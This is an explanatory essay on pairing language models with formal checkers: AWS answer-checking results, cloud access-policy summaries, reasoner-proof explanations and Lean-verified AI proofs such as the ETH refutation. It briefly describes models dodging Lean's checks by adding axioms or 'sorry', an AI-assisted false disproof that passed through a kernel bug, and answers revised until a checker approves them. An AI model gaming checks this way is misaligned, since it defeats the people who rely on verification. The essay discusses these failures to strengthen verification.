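### Ten wrong approvals out of 179

For their main test, An and colleagues adapted ConditionalQA, a set of questions about documents. Many of its answers are right only under certain conditions. They kept 377 correct answers and added 186 that a checker should not approve. Of these, 112 contradicted the document, often because the researchers had changed "yes" to "no". Another 56 lacked a necessary condition, four combined contradictory answers, and 14 were for questions the document does not answer. The service checked each answer three times, using policy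 models that nobody had vetted, for a total of 1,689 decisions.

At the strictest setting, where all three translations have to agree, the results were as follows:

| | Correct answers | Answers it should not approve |
|---|---|---|
| Approved as valid | 169 | 10 |
| Not approved | 962 | 548 |

Three measures can be calculated from these numbers:

- Soundness rate: 1 − 10/1,689 = 99.4%
- Precision: 169/(169 + 10) = 94.4%
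- Recall: 169/(169 + 962) = 14.9%

An and colleagues' "soundness" rate is one minus the share of all decisions that are wrong approvals. This differs from logical soundness because the solver could have been logically sound in all 1,689 decisions and still produced the ten wrong approvals from a bad translation or a bad rule.

Precision is the more useful measure for a customer who has just received an approved answer, and it implies a 5.6% chance that the answer is wrong. The service failed to formalize the text in five of the 1,689 decisions, but these failures don't lower the 5.6%, because the service can approve only answers it has formalized. The figure is rough because each answer was checked three times, so the ten wrong approvals may involve as few as four different answers. A true share of 3% or 10% would be compatible with the result.

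The soundness rate depends heavily on how often the chatbot is right. A checker that approved every answer would score about 67% on this test, because that share of the answers was correct. If the chatbot were right 99% of the time, the same checker would score 99%. A checker that approved nothing would score 100% in either case.

The table below applies the service's error rates from the test to chatbots of different quality. It assumes these rates stay the same, which they may not.

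| Share of the chatbot's answers that are correct | Soundness rate if everything is approved | Soundness rate with the service | Share of approvals that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 99% | 99.98% | 0.1% |
| 90% | 90% | 99.8% | 1.3% |
| 50% | 50% | 99.1% | 10.7% |
| 25% | 25% | 98.7% | 26.5% |

If a chatbot is often wrong, more than a quarter of its approved answers could be wrong even with a soundness rate near 99%. A company therefore needs to know how often its own chatbot is right before it can interpret the figure. An and colleagues made most of the test's wrong answers by mechanically altering correct ones, and they acknowledge that these may differ from a real chatbot's mistakes.

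### Language models as judges

A simpler way to check an answer is to give a language model the policy document and ask it whether the answer is correct. An and colleagues tested several checkers of this kind on the same 1,689 decisions. SelfCheckGPT, the last in the table, compares an answer with other answers that a model generates.

| Checker | Right approvals | Wrong approvals | Soundness rate | Recall | Share of approvals that are wrong |
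|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AWS service, three of three translations agree | 169 | 10 | 99.4% | 14.9% | 5.6% |
| AWS service, two of three agree | 191 | 14 | 99.2% | 16.9% | 6.8% |
| AWS service, one translation | 317 | 27 | 98.4% | 28.0% | 7.8% |
| Three language-model judges, unanimous | 366 | 30 | 98.2% | 32.4% | 7.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 400 | 35 | 97.9% | 35.4% | 8.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 with extended thinking | 622 | 49 | 97.1% | 55.0% | 7.3% |
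| SelfCheckGPT | 976 | 118 | 93.0% | 86.3% | 10.8% |

When allowed to reason before answering, Claude Sonnet 4.5 approved almost five times as many wrong answers as the strictest AWS setting. But it also approved 3.7 times as many correct answers, so the share of its approvals that were wrong was only slightly higher (7.3% versus 5.6%). With so few wrong approvals, that difference could be due to chance.

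Much of the service's lead in the soundness rate comes from approving less. If a company used Claude with extended thinking and discarded four out of five approvals at random, about 124 right approvals and ten wrong ones would remain. The soundness rate would be 99.4%, but the checker would be no better. The AWS service gave 169 right approvals and also ten wrong ones, which is better than random discarding, but a much smaller advantage than the soundness rates suggest.

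The formal rules may make a checker stricter even without a solver. In a separate comparison, when the three judges read the rules from the service's first stage instead of the original document, their wrong approvals fell from 26 to 18 and their correct approvals from 304 to 259.

LINC, which also translates text into logic, was the only other system in the paper to reach a soundness rate of 99%. It approved one wrong answer but only 75 correct ones, and it failed to formalize the text in 696 of the 1,689 decisions.

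These numbers don't measure another disadvantage of the language-model judges, whose explanations are also generated text and may be as plausible and wrong as the two Claude models' reasoning about the park. The AWS service returns the formulas and rules behind a valid verdict, so an auditor can rerun the proof and look for the faulty step.

### Agreement between translations

The service relies on agreement between translations to catch misreadings. As in VERIMED, a solver compares the translations by meaning. Each claim's confidence score is the share of translations that support it. If two models translate the chatbot's answer about the park as "entry is not allowed" and the third as "entry is allowed", the first claim gets 2/3 and the second 1/3. The default setting requires 3/3, so the verdict is "translation ambiguous".

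Requiring three matching translations instead of using one cut wrong approvals from 27 to 10 (63%) and correct approvals from 317 to 169 (47%). For every wrong approval it prevented, the requirement also blocked almost nine correct ones.

If the three translations had erred independently, almost no wrong approvals would have remained. The ten that remained must come from misreadings the models shared or from mistakes in the rules. More translations cannot reveal a mistaken rule, because the solver checks every translation against the same policy model.

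*Stratified Consistency Distillation for Natural Language Formalization* (Hou, Erata and colleagues, 2026) uses a method similar to Kiro's, grouping ten translations of a text by meaning. When two groups compete, a language model chooses between them, whereas Kiro would ask the user. Hou, Erata and colleagues found that the largest group is usually right when it dominates, but becomes less reliable as disagreement grows.

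They used the chosen translations to train a small model, Qwen2.5-7B. On a benchmark of logical statements, its first translation was equivalent to the reference 44.1% of the time, up from 15.6% before training. Another model in the comparison, Qwen3-14B, got 42.7% right on the first attempt, and nine more attempts produced no additional correct translations. If those attempts were nearly identical, their agreement would not be evidence that they were right. AWS uses several different models, which should reduce this problem, though models trained on similar text can still misread a statement in the same way.

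### Vetting an airline's refund policy

The results so far come from unvetted policy models. An and colleagues measured what vetting adds by testing two versions of the rules in Ryanair's refund policy on 62 statements and answers, 44 of them correct.

Without vetting, the service approved 13 answers, two of which were wrong. Its soundness rate was 96.8%, below the 99% that AWS aims for. After several person-hours of work on the rules, it approved 20 answers, all correct, and recall rose from 25% to 45.5%. With only 20 approvals, the true share of wrong approvals could still be as high as 14%. The people who revised the rules had also run about two thirds of the tests while they worked.

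The mistakes they corrected resemble those in the translations of traffic law. Early in the document, Ryanair states that passengers get no refund if their flight operated and they didn't travel. Later it lists exceptions, including passengers the airline refused to let on board. The language model turned both passages into rules without giving the exception priority. When a chatbot correctly told such a passenger that a refund was due, the service returned "impossible" and displayed the two conflicting rules, which made the fault easy to find.

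The airline also had to decide what another passage meant. The passage offers a possible refund if a flight is delayed by at least five hours, but doesn't make clear whether a passenger who takes the delayed flight can still claim one. Whichever reading the experts choose, the service will apply it to every later answer.

### Revising answers until they pass

When an answer fails, the chatbot can revise it using the solver's feedback, such as the two cases in the park example. An and colleagues tried this with vetted policies from six businesses, and the share of valid answers rose from 9% to 46% after three rounds of revision. On the ConditionalQA answers, with unvetted rules, the share rose only from 10.5% to 19.2% after three rounds and 23.6% after ten.

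In both experiments the service itself decided which answers were valid, so the figures do not show how many of the revised answers were right. Repeated attempts also make it more likely that the service will approve a wrong answer. If each attempt had the 1.8% chance of wrongful approval from the main test, and the attempts were independent, the chance of at least one wrongful approval in ten attempts would be about one in six.

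Human labels were available for the 14 questions that the documents do not answer. After up to ten revisions, the service had approved a made-up answer to one of them. The three language-model judges had unanimously approved answers to nine, and each of the other three methods had approved answers to all 14. The service did much better than the judges on these questions, but 14 are too few for a precise comparison.

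Within five rounds of revision, 83% of the answers that contradicted the policy became valid, as did 69% of the satisfiable ones. Only 25% of the ambiguous answers and none of the impossible ones became valid, because the fault was often in the policy model and rewording the answer could not fix it.

A revised answer can also be valid but unhelpful. "Without credits, $35.40 is not enough" follows from the park's rules, so it would pass. But a visitor who read it might stay home even though she has enough money to get in.

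### The case for a cautious filter

An and colleagues deliberately accept the low recall, which they describe as "more deferrals, not more failures". A chatbot that wrongly tells customers they qualify for a loan at 0% interest can repeat the error thousands of times before anyone notices. If the service withholds a correct answer, the chatbot can revise it or staff can take over.

They chose the soundness rate over precision after talking to customers. A company with thousands of conversations a day wants to know how likely any one of them is to end in a wrong approval, which is a reasonable question when planning for legal risk. An and colleagues point out that the rate must be read alongside recall, because a checker that approves nothing gets a perfect score.

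Their argument holds only if someone deals with the deferred answers. In the main test the service deferred 1,510 of 1,689 decisions, or 89%. Of the deferred decisions, 64% concerned correct answers, compared with 67% of all decisions in the test, so a failure to approve is almost no evidence that an answer is wrong. Staff who review a long list of mostly correct answers may start to approve them without checking, just as clinicians dismiss most drug alerts. The verdict "invalid" and the conflicting rules should help reviewers more than knowing only that an answer did not pass. The service also takes an average of 5 to 15 seconds per answer, which adds to the customer's wait.

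Deferral can also harm the customer. A bank customer can safely wait a day to hear about an interest rate, but a person who asks whether she qualifies for food assistance and gets no answer may not apply. The soundness rate does not include this as an error.

Even the wrong approvals may be too frequent for some uses. Matt Garman, the head of AWS, told a conference in December 2026 that an error rate of 0.1% is too high for an AI agent that takes 1,000 steps in a row, as Mzekandaba (2026) reports in *AWS creates gateway to ‘trust’ AI agents*. He put the chance of completing all the steps without an error at about 35% (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ is closer to 37%). An error in one customer's case does not spoil the others, as it can in a chain of steps, but wrong approvals still made up 0.6% of all decisions at the strictest setting in the main test.

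The approach also suits some subjects better than others. An AWS scientist writing in Fortune (2025) recommends it for fields where axioms can separate true statements from false ones, such as eligibility for family medical leave. The scientist doubts that axioms can define what makes a song good, or that anyone can prove a furnace will not break. Refund policies fall in between, as the passage about delayed flights shows.

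### Checking actions instead of sentences

At the same conference, AWS introduced Greenlight, a service that checks what AI agents do. *AWS Greenlight uses math to stop AI agents from breaking company rules* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes how a language model drafts rules from a company's documents and records, and a reasoner checks these rules for conflicts. Before approving a rule, staff can see which past actions it would have blocked. Greenlight then checks each of the agent's tool calls (requests to other software) and blocks any that break the rules. The agent cannot change the rules because the check runs outside it.

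A tool call usually has named fields, such as a booking number, an amount and a reason for a refund. A solver can check these against the rules directly, without translating a sentence first. This should avoid many of the earlier service's misreadings and ambiguous translations, though AWS has not yet shown how much difference it makes.

The fields can still contain wrong information. If an agent misreads a message from a passenger who missed the flight and enters "denied boarding" as the reason, the call satisfies the refund rule and the payment goes through. To prevent this, the airline would have to check the reason against its own boarding records.

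## Explaining formal results in plain language: cloud access rules

When a program refuses a payment or puts an alert on a patient's record, the person affected usually wants to know why. A reasoner can return its derivation, which lists the facts, rules and steps it used, but few patients or customers can read one. A language model can turn the derivation into a friendly paragraph. A mistake in that paragraph doesn't make the conclusion wrong, but people also act on the reason they are given.

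### What an explanation has to preserve

A faithful explanation mentions every premise the reasoner used and adds none. It keeps each rule's exceptions and direction, so that "every anticoagulant is a drug" doesn't become "every drug is an anticoagulant". For Ana's bleeding alert, this explanation would be enough: "Your record lists warfarin, which is an anticoagulant, and ibuprofen, which is an anti-inflammatory painkiller. The clinic puts a bleeding alert on the record of anyone who takes both kinds of drug."

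These three are just as fluent:

| Explanation | Fault | What Ana might do |
|---|---|---|
| "You have a bleeding alert because you take warfarin." | Leaves out ibuprofen | Stop the warfarin and risk a clot |
| "You have a bleeding alert because you take warfarin and ibuprofen and have had a stomach ulcer." | Adds an ulcer | Ignore the alert, because she has never had an ulcer |
| "Only people who take both kinds of drug are at risk, so you will be safe once you stop the ibuprofen." | Turns "if" into "only if" | Overlook signs of bleeding from warfarin alone |

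A model could easily add the ulcer from its training, because ulcers raise the risk of bleeding. Exceptions are easy to leave out because they often have no visible effect on the result. If the clinic's rule exempted painkilling gels, the words "anyone who takes both kinds of drug" would misstate the rule, and Ana would not learn that a gel might be an option.

Logicians call a set of premises a justification if it entails the conclusion but would not if any premise were removed. Ana's four triples and the rule form one. A conclusion can have several justifications, as Yang, Chen and Sattler (2026) point out in *Large Language Model for OWL Proofs*. If Ana also took naproxen, another anti-inflammatory painkiller, an explanation that mentioned only ibuprofen would describe a correct derivation, but the alert would remain after she stopped taking ibuprofen.

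Yang and colleagues also tested whether models can find the justification for a conclusion themselves. They gave OpenAI's o4-mini conclusions from SNOMED CT, the clinical terminology, with the necessary axioms mixed among irrelevant ones. The share of derivations that were correct in every step fell from 80.3% with one irrelevant axiom for each necessary one to 56.0% with twenty for each. These figures count only answers in the required format, and the share of answers in that format also fell, from 92% to 62%. A reasoner finds the premises without such losses, so it makes sense to leave that step to the reasoner and use the model only to word the explanation.

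### What models understand of an access policy

The most detailed test of such a division of work concerns access policies, the rules for who may read, change or delete files a company keeps with a cloud provider. Each statement in an Amazon policy allows or denies certain users certain actions on certain files, sometimes only under certain conditions. A request succeeds only if at least one statement allows it and none denies it.

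Vatsa, Hall and Eiers (2026), in *Neurosymbolic Characterization for Reliable Access Control Policy Analysis*, give the example of a musician who wants to publish some songs and their lyrics. The policy has two statements:

1. Allow everyone to read every file.
2. Deny everyone every file except those that match `mp3s/A1/*.mp3` or `lyrics/A1/*.txt`.

The asterisk stands for any characters. Together the statements make public only the songs and lyrics in two folders, but someone who read only the first statement would think everything was public. Vatsa and colleagues cite leaks of customer data at Dow Jones and Verizon in which the systems followed their settings exactly, but the settings did not match what the administrators believed they had written.

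The researchers tested how well models understand such policies on 587 examples, made by varying 41 policies from user forums. A model explained each policy in English, then rebuilt the policy in a fresh conversation from that explanation alone. It then explained the rebuilt policy. The two explanations were very similar, with similarity scores between 90.7% and 96.0% for the reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. But, as with the dialysis requirements, a missing "except" may hardly change such a score.

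A solver compared the policies themselves. Most of the reasoning models rebuilt between 86.4% and 93.7% of them correctly. The Claude model rebuilt only 36.0%, although its explanations were about as consistent as the others'. The models without a reasoning stage rebuilt between 15.4% and 45.8%.

The models also had to predict the outcome of 20 requests for each policy, ten that it allows and ten that it denies. The reasoning models got between 59.1% and 67.9% right, where guessing would give 50%. Yet a model could rebuild nine policies in ten. A likely reason is that an explanation can restate each statement in turn, which is enough to rebuild the policy, without working out how the statements combine. An administrator who wants to know whether strangers can read the payroll needs the combined effect. The best model in the study was Grok 3, from early 2025, and current models would probably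 do better.

Vatsa and colleagues argue from these results that, in general, a language model is unnecessary if an administrator can specify a policy completely and without ambiguity, because ordinary software can compile it. If the specification is ambiguous, they argue, there is nothing to check the model's version against. This argument is a little too simple, because people often recognize what they want only when they see it. An administrator who can't write a complete specification may still notice a file that should stay closed in an exact list of the files a policy opens. The researchers' own tool, PolicySummarizer, produces such a list.

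### How PolicySummarizer works

The tool uses a language model for only one of its steps:

1. A program translates the policy into a logical formula that is true of exactly the requests the policy allows.
2. A second program turns the formula into a finite automaton, a simple machine that reads a string of characters one at a time and then accepts or rejects it. It keeps only the part of each request that names the file.
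3. A standard procedure converts the automaton into a regular expression, a pattern that describes the same file names. For the musician's policy, this exact expression has more than 4,000 characters.
4. A language model, Claude Sonnet 4, writes a shorter expression. For the musician, it is `(mp3s/A1/.*\.mp3)|(lyrics/A1/.*\.txt)`, where `.*` stands for any characters, `\.` for a dot and `|` for "or".
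5. A program compares the two expressions by counting the file names that each one accepts.
6. If the similarity reaches a threshold chosen by the user, the tool displays the short expression. Otherwise it displays the exact one.

The similarity is the number of names that both expressions accept, divided by the number that at least one accepts. For example, if the exact expression accepts ten names and the short one accepts nine of these plus two others, they share nine names out of twelve, so the similarity is 75%. There are infinitely many possible names, so the program counts only those up to a maximum length, which was 100 characters for Amazon's policies and 250 for Microsoft's and Google's.

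Vatsa and colleagues tested the tool on 746 policies from the three companies. The model made five attempts at each policy, and the tool kept the best one. The short expressions had an average similarity of 93% to the exact ones. They matched for 689 policies, scored zero or close to it for 34, and fell in between for 23. The model did worse when it had to generalize from a sample of permitted names instead of shortening the exact expression, averaging 72% instead of 91% on Amazon's policies.

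The same method can compare two policies. One formula describes the requests that only the old policy allows, and another describes the requests that only the new policy allows. The tool then summarizes each.

### What a threshold below 100% lets through

A summary can meet a 99% threshold and still omit a whole folder, because the count gives most weight to whichever pattern leaves the most characters free. The musician's pattern for songs fixes 12 characters, so a name of up to 100 characters has up to 88 free ones. The pattern for lyrics fixes 14 and leaves up to 86. With 95 printable characters, there are about 95 × 95 = 9,025 times as many possible song names as lyrics names. A summary that left out the lyrics folder would therefore score 99.99%, while one that left out the songs instead would score 0.01%.

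A harmless mistake can also produce a very low score. If the short expression were missing the dot and accepted song names ending in "mp3" instead of ".mp3", it would accept about 95 times as many names as it should, and the similarity would drop to about 1%, though hardly any real file has a name that ends in "mp3" without the dot. The score measures how many possible names the two expressions share, but an administrator cares about the files that exist and how sensitive they are.

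Suppose the policy also allowed access to one file, payroll.csv, and the summary did not mention it. Omitting one name out of more than 10¹⁷⁰ changes the score so little that ordinary computer arithmetic would round the score to 100%. So even a threshold of 100% is safe only if the program compares the counts exactly or tests directly whether the two expressions are equivalent.

Vatsa and colleagues recommend a threshold of 100% for reviews where a mistake would be serious, and suggest lower thresholds only for exploration. Their results support this, as a threshold of 95% would have let through only three more summaries out of 746. For the other policies without a perfect match, about 8% of the total, the administrator gets the exact expression, which is correct but may help no more than the policy itself if it runs to thousands of characters.

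Even with a perfect score, the two expressions might differ for names longer than the limit. The summary also covers only which files a policy gives access to, not who may use them, what those users may do or under what conditions. A policy that lets one accountant read a folder would have the same summary as one that lets everyone delete it. The automaton contains this information until the second step discards it, so the researchers expect to be able to extend the tool to include it.

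### The user study

Forty-one volunteers, all graduate students or software engineers, tried the tool in an online survey. They acted as security auditors in two scenarios. In the first, a policy contained several narrow statements and one broad statement that opened all the company's storage. In the second, they compared an old and a new version of a policy and listed what had become accessible and what no longer was.

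| Task | Right answers from the policy's text | Right answers with PolicySummarizer |
|---|---|---|
| List everything the policy opens | 25 of 41 | 41 of 41 |
| Name one open location outside the reports | 29 of 41 | 35 of 41 |
| List what the new version adds | 18 of 41 | 39 of 41 |
| List what the new version removes | 16 of 41 | 38 of 41 |

The last task was the hardest, and the share of right answers rose from 39% to 93%. The two versions were written differently but had the same effect, so the right answer was that nothing had been removed. Most people who read only the text thought the effect had changed.

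All the participants worked from the text first and then used the tool, because the tool would have revealed the answers. Some of them may therefore have improved just by rereading the policies. To estimate this effect, the researchers attributed the whole gain on the second task, where the number of wrong answers fell by half from twelve, to repetition. If half of the wrong answers on the hardest task had also disappeared, 28 or 29 people would have been right, but 38 were. The estimate is reasonable, but a group that saw the text twice would have shown how much repetition helped.

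The hardest task also shows little about the language model, because when two policies are equivalent, the published algorithm has no differences to summarize and stops before calling the model. The exact comparison probably caused the rise to 93%. No one in the study worked from an ordinary chatbot's explanation or from the unsimplified expression, so the results don't show how much the simplification helped.

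These findings come from access rules and may not carry over to medicine or benefits. PolicySummarizer can check its explanation because the explanation is a formal expression. Ana needs a sentence, and a program can compare that sentence with her derivation only after a person or another program translates it into logic, which can introduce errors. Software engineers can also read a pattern like `lyrics/A1/.*\.txt`, which most patients cannot.

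### Models that explain a reasoner's proof

*ProofTeller* (Jobanputra, Kovtunova and colleagues, 2025) also provides some evidence on how well language models explain proofs in ordinary sentences. It gave nine models correct proofs that reasoners had produced about cells, recipes and drones. For each proof, the models had to pick up to three key steps, write a summary, and write a short message to a particular reader, such as a school pupil or a drone pilot.

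One proof started from a damaged rotor and an unbalanced drone, and derived a damage warning, then a general warning, and finally a level 5 warning. A person wrote, "Warning! Propeller p1 has detached and drone d is unbalanced!" SmolLM3, a small model, wrote in effect that the drone had a damage warning because of a damage warning. This adds no false information, but a pilot can't act on it.

The models tended to pick steps close to the conclusion, where the proof has already replaced the rotor with general terms like "warning". The two students who provided the human answers picked steps from all parts of the proofs. For the drones, the students' choices were on average at least halfway back from the conclusion to the original facts.

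Five people rated the texts from four of the nine models. The models' summaries scored between 3.76 and 4.00 out of 5 for faithfulness, while the students' scored 4.80. Llama 3.1 8B repeatedly called two classes "equivalent" when, in the proof, one was only a subclass of the other, which adds the claim that the reverse also holds. Yet an automatic comparison with the wording of the students' texts had ranked this model among the best. All nine models are small or date from 2025 or earlier, so the strongest current ones may make fewer such mistakes.

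In a follow-up published in July 2026, Jobanputra and colleagues asked whether a model needs the whole proof or just the justification, which leaves out the steps in between. Seven experts compared pairs of messages. For the drones, they preferred the message based on the full proof in 82.5% of cases. In one pair, that message warned of a possible crash into a rock ahead, while the justification-based message gave the rock's grid position, so the pilot had to work out the danger. For cells, the experts more often preferred the message based on the justification (45% against 17.5%, with the rest undecided), perhaps because it kept specific terms such as the name of a cancer. Both kinds of input therefore have to be tested on each subject.

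### Fixed templates and free paraphrase

A program can also write the explanation from fixed templates, as Amazon's service does when it displays a company's rules. Baldazzi, Bellomarini and colleagues (2024), in *Please, Vadalog, tell me why*, describe a system for financial analysts that does this and then has a language model, Llama 2, improve the style. One of its rules is that a company controls another if it controls more than half of the shares, directly or through companies it controls. Company A owns 56% of B, and B owns 62% of C. The template has the form "Since …, then …", and the program fills it in for each step:

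- Since A owns 0.56 shares of B, then A controls 0.56 of B via B.
- Since A controls 0.56 of B via B and 0.56 is higher than 0.5, then A controls B.
- Since A controls B and B owns 0.62 shares of C, then A controls 0.62 of C via B.
- Since A controls 0.62 of C via B and 0.62 is higher than 0.5, then A controls C.

This would be tedious to read at length, but it includes every premise. Llama 2's version is shorter and flows better. In it, A's ownership of 56% of B "translates to its control over B", and the 50% limit appears only for C. The conclusion is still right, but the second step omits a premise. A reader might think that any shareholding brings control, even one of 30%.

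Templates avoid such omissions because the program fills in every premise from the derivation. They can still be wrong. If someone writes the template for "takes" as "has a prescription for", every explanation that uses it for Ana's over-the-counter ibuprofen will wrongly describe the drug as prescribed. But a pharmacist can review a template once, whereas each free paraphrase may contain a new mistake.

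The awkward style can be partly fixed. In *Template-based Explainable Inference over High-Stakes Financial Knowledge Graphs*, Colombo, Baldazzi and colleagues (2024) analyse the rules in advance, find the patterns in which they can combine, and prepare fluent text for each pattern. They report that the resulting explanations are similar in quality to those of language models and are guaranteed to leave nothing out. The system uses no language model when it runs, so a central bank doesn't have to send confidential data to an outside company.

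Another approach gives the model the formula along with a template's output and has it smooth the wording. In an example from *Ontology-Grounded, Reasoner-Verified Benchmarks for Evaluating LLM Reasoning in Scientific AI* (2026), a program produces the phrase "something that member of crystal that has some relational quality angle of misalignment", and the model turns it into a grammatical description of something with a crystal as a member. Including the formula should make errors less likely, but it does not detect them. In text for a patient, a clinic could put the smoothed version above the template's sentences so that a pharmacist can compare the two.

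It is also unclear how much smoother text helps readers. *LLM-Generated Explanations Do Not Suffice for Ultra-Strong Machine Learning* (2025) reports that explanations written by language models received higher ratings for quality but gave learners no advantage over working things out alone. *In the Heart of the Beholder*, by Borgwardt, Hirsch and colleagues, cites their earlier studies, in which people preferred short proofs, and proofs drawn as trees, to proofs written as text. A small diagram showing how warfarin and ibuprofen lead to the alert might suit Ana better than either kind of paragraph.

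Borgwardt and colleagues also studied explanations for conclusions that a reasoner did not draw, which matter when an alert is absent or an office refuses a benefit. If Ana's ibuprofen is missing from her record, a counterexample would describe a situation that fits the record but in which she takes no anti-inflammatory painkiller. The other method, abduction, searches for facts that would produce the conclusion if added. Here it would return "Ana takes an anti-inflammatory painkiller", and a nurse could ask her whether she does. Among 63 computer science students, neither kind of explanation improved results on a logic test. The averages were 21.5 points out of 24 with counterexamples, 20.8 with abduction and 21.2 with no explanation, but the test was too easy to show much difference. In interviews with 18 people who regularly edit ontologies, 16 preferred abduction to no help, and ten preferred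 it to counterexamples.

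## Mathematics: language models with a proof checker

A mathematician can require a language model to write its proof in a language that a program can check. This combination works better than any in the earlier cases, and in autumn 2026 it settled problems that had been open for decades. The proof checker in the best-known cases was Lean. Leonardo de Moura, who also created the solver Z3, developed the first version of Lean at Microsoft in 2013 to prove that code is correct, according to Lance Fortnow's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026).

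### How Lean checks a proof

Every proof in Lean starts from a formal statement. This one means that the sum of two even numbers is even:

`theorem sum_even (a b : Nat) (ha : ∃ k, a = k + k) (hb : ∃ m, b = m + m) : ∃ j, a + b = j + j`

`Nat` stands for the whole numbers from zero up, and ∃ means "there is". The brackets contain the assumptions that a is twice some number k and b is twice some number m. The conclusion is that a + b is twice some number j.

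To prove this, a model has to give a j and show that it works. If it tries k × m, Lean rejects the proof, because k + k + m + m does not always equal k × m + k × m (with k = 1 and m = 2, the first is 6 and the second is 4). The model can then try k + m, which works. The wrong guess uses some computing time but cannot make the finished proof wrong.

Lean's kernel, a small central component, checks every step of a proof against the axioms, the definitions and the theorems already proved. A model can still get around this check by adding an axiom of its own or by marking a gap with the keyword "sorry". *Lecture 6 — Auto-formalization of mathematics with Lean* therefore teaches students to have Lean list the axioms a theorem depends on.

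Lean also requires proofs of steps that mathematicians skip. Fortnow's *Complexity and Lean* (2026) gives an example from a classic proof about randomized algorithms, which needs n^k × 2^(−n) to be less than 1. With k = 3, this is false for every n from 2 to 9. Mathematicians accept this gap on paper, but Lean requires a separate proof for the short inputs. Formalizing major theorems used to take teams of volunteers, but language models can now write the Lean code. By early September 2026, Anthropic had formalized the whole proof of Fermat's Last Theorem.

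The kernel is software and can have bugs. In July 2026, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, an open problem about whole numbers, and Lean accepted it. *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026) explains that the disproof exploited a missing check in the kernel, which de Moura's team fixed within an hour of the bug report. The disproof had also passed a week-old version of an independent checker, through an unrelated bug. Lean's developers recommend running several checkers, since a false proof then has to get past all of them. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) describes a newer checker that is itself formally verified. Mathematicians used it in November to check the AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

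### The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis

3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether a list of conditions can all be true together. Each condition joins up to three yes-or-no variables, as in "x or y or not z". With n variables there are 2^n possible settings, which is more than 10^30 for 100 variables. In 1999, Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), which states that there is a fixed number c, greater than zero, such that every algorithm for 3-SAT needs time 2^(cn). If ETH is true, better algorithms might lower the exponent from n to, say, n/10, but never below cn. According to Novaknown's *Anthropic's AI-written ETH Proof Was Checked by Copies of the Same AI* (2026), more than 800 papers assume ETH or a stronger hypothesis.

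On 26 October 2026, OpenAI published a refutation by one of its models, and Anthropic released another soon afterwards. Fortnow's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) gives the running time in OpenAI's paper. Leaving aside a much smaller factor, it is 2 to the power of a constant times

n × (log log n) / √(log n)

The fraction that multiplies n shrinks towards zero as n grows, so for large enough n the algorithm beats 2^(cn) for any c.

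OpenAI's Lean proof covers a slightly slower running time than the paper's, with (log log n)² in place of log log n, as Popular AI (2026) explains in *Did OpenAI just break a fundamental rule of computer science?* The fraction, now (log log n)² / √(log n), still goes to zero, but more slowly. With logarithms to base 2, it equals 1 when log n is 2^16 (16² / 2^8) and about 0.0015 when log n is 2^40 (40² / 2^20). The Lean theorem is therefore weaker than the paper's, but it still refutes ETH.

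Those values of n are far too large to matter in practice. Szeider (2026) calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that the paper's faster algorithm tries every setting unless the input has at least 2^131071 variables and clauses, more than any computer could store. The discovery will not speed up the solvers that check dialysis requirements or refund policies.

### What people had to judge

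Lean cannot detect when a statement differs from what its author meant. If a model dropped the last "+ j" from the theorem about even numbers, the theorem would conclude only that a + b equals some number j. That is trivially true, and Lean would accept a one-line proof of it under the name `sum_even`.

The ETH statement has more places where this could happen, because it has to define 3-SAT, an algorithm and a unit of time. If the definition of a machine allowed it to test all 2^n settings of the variables in one step, a fast algorithm would be easy to write. Lean would accept the disproof of the formal statement, but ETH itself would remain unresolved. Someone who knows the field has to check the definitions for such errors.

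Szeider read OpenAI's statement and found that it correctly expresses the intended result, with the weaker bound. Anthropic kept its statement file short so that people could check it, and warns in its documentation that "no machine checks that this file says what the paper says". Anthropic used AI models to compare its Lean proof with the printed one.

Neither company had formalized the step from its own model of a computer to a standard one. Outside researchers did this in Lean in early November, as Alkan (2026) reports in *Exponential Time Hypothesis Disproof by AI Awaits Expert Verdict*. Carlos Toledo, who worked on this step, says that whether the formal definition agrees with the usual one "remains a reading, not a theorem" (quoted by Novaknown), meaning that people still have to judge it.

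Whether the Lean proof follows the paper's argument matters less. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, argue that OpenAI's Lean proof about the equations of fluid flow does not correspond to its written proof. Such a mismatch does not undermine the theorem in the Lean file, but it means that Lean has not verified the written argument. For ETH, Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali posted simpler proofs within days, and Cook (2026) describes another in *An elementary refutation of ETH*. Impagliazzo, Paturi and Ryan Williams are also organizing a public examination of the result.

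### Why benefit and safety rules are harder

Bastounis and colleagues distinguish two tasks that are both called autoformalization. In one, people have already agreed on a formal statement and the machine only has to produce a proof that Lean accepts. In the other, the machine has to translate a whole text, including its definitions, without changing the meaning. They prove that resolving the ambiguities in mathematical text is, in general, harder than any problem a computer can solve. No program can therefore get every text right, though one could still get a particular page right.

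ETH is close to the first task. Specialists had used the same definition for 27 years, so they knew what the formal statement should contain. An agency that has a model encode its benefit rules faces the second task. The model writes the formal statement, and there is usually no agreed formal version to compare it with. Even the judges who read the Texas lane rule disagreed about what it meant.

Another difference is that a proof checker takes over the hardest part of the work in mathematics but the easiest part in a benefits office. In the ETH case, the statement is short and the proof is very hard to follow. OpenAI's first version was "completely unreadable", according to a report in Science that Novaknown cites, and a team spent ten days rewriting it. For Rosa, the mother of two who applied for food assistance, the derivation only compares her income of $2,750 with a limit of $2,800. Nearly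 all the possible errors are in the rule, such as the wrong household size or a missing exception.

Mathematicians can also tolerate many failures, because a problem the model fails to solve just stays open, whereas a benefits office can't leave most applications undecided. Fortnow notes in *Open No More* (2026) that OpenAI's model solved fewer than 10% of the problems given to it before the company's October release of 722 papers.

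An agency could come closer to the mathematicians' position by having specialists review a formal version of a rule and then adopting that version as the official one. A program could then check every later edit and decision against it. But the specialists would have to catch every error, because any left in the official version would affect everyone.

### Will stronger models make reasoners unnecessary?

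The models that refuted ETH are far better at reasoning than those of a year earlier. *Position* (Kong, Zhang and Liu, 2026) argues that a separate checker will still be worth having despite such progress if the rules are strict and someone can specify them, checking an answer takes little work compared with finding one, and violations have serious consequences.

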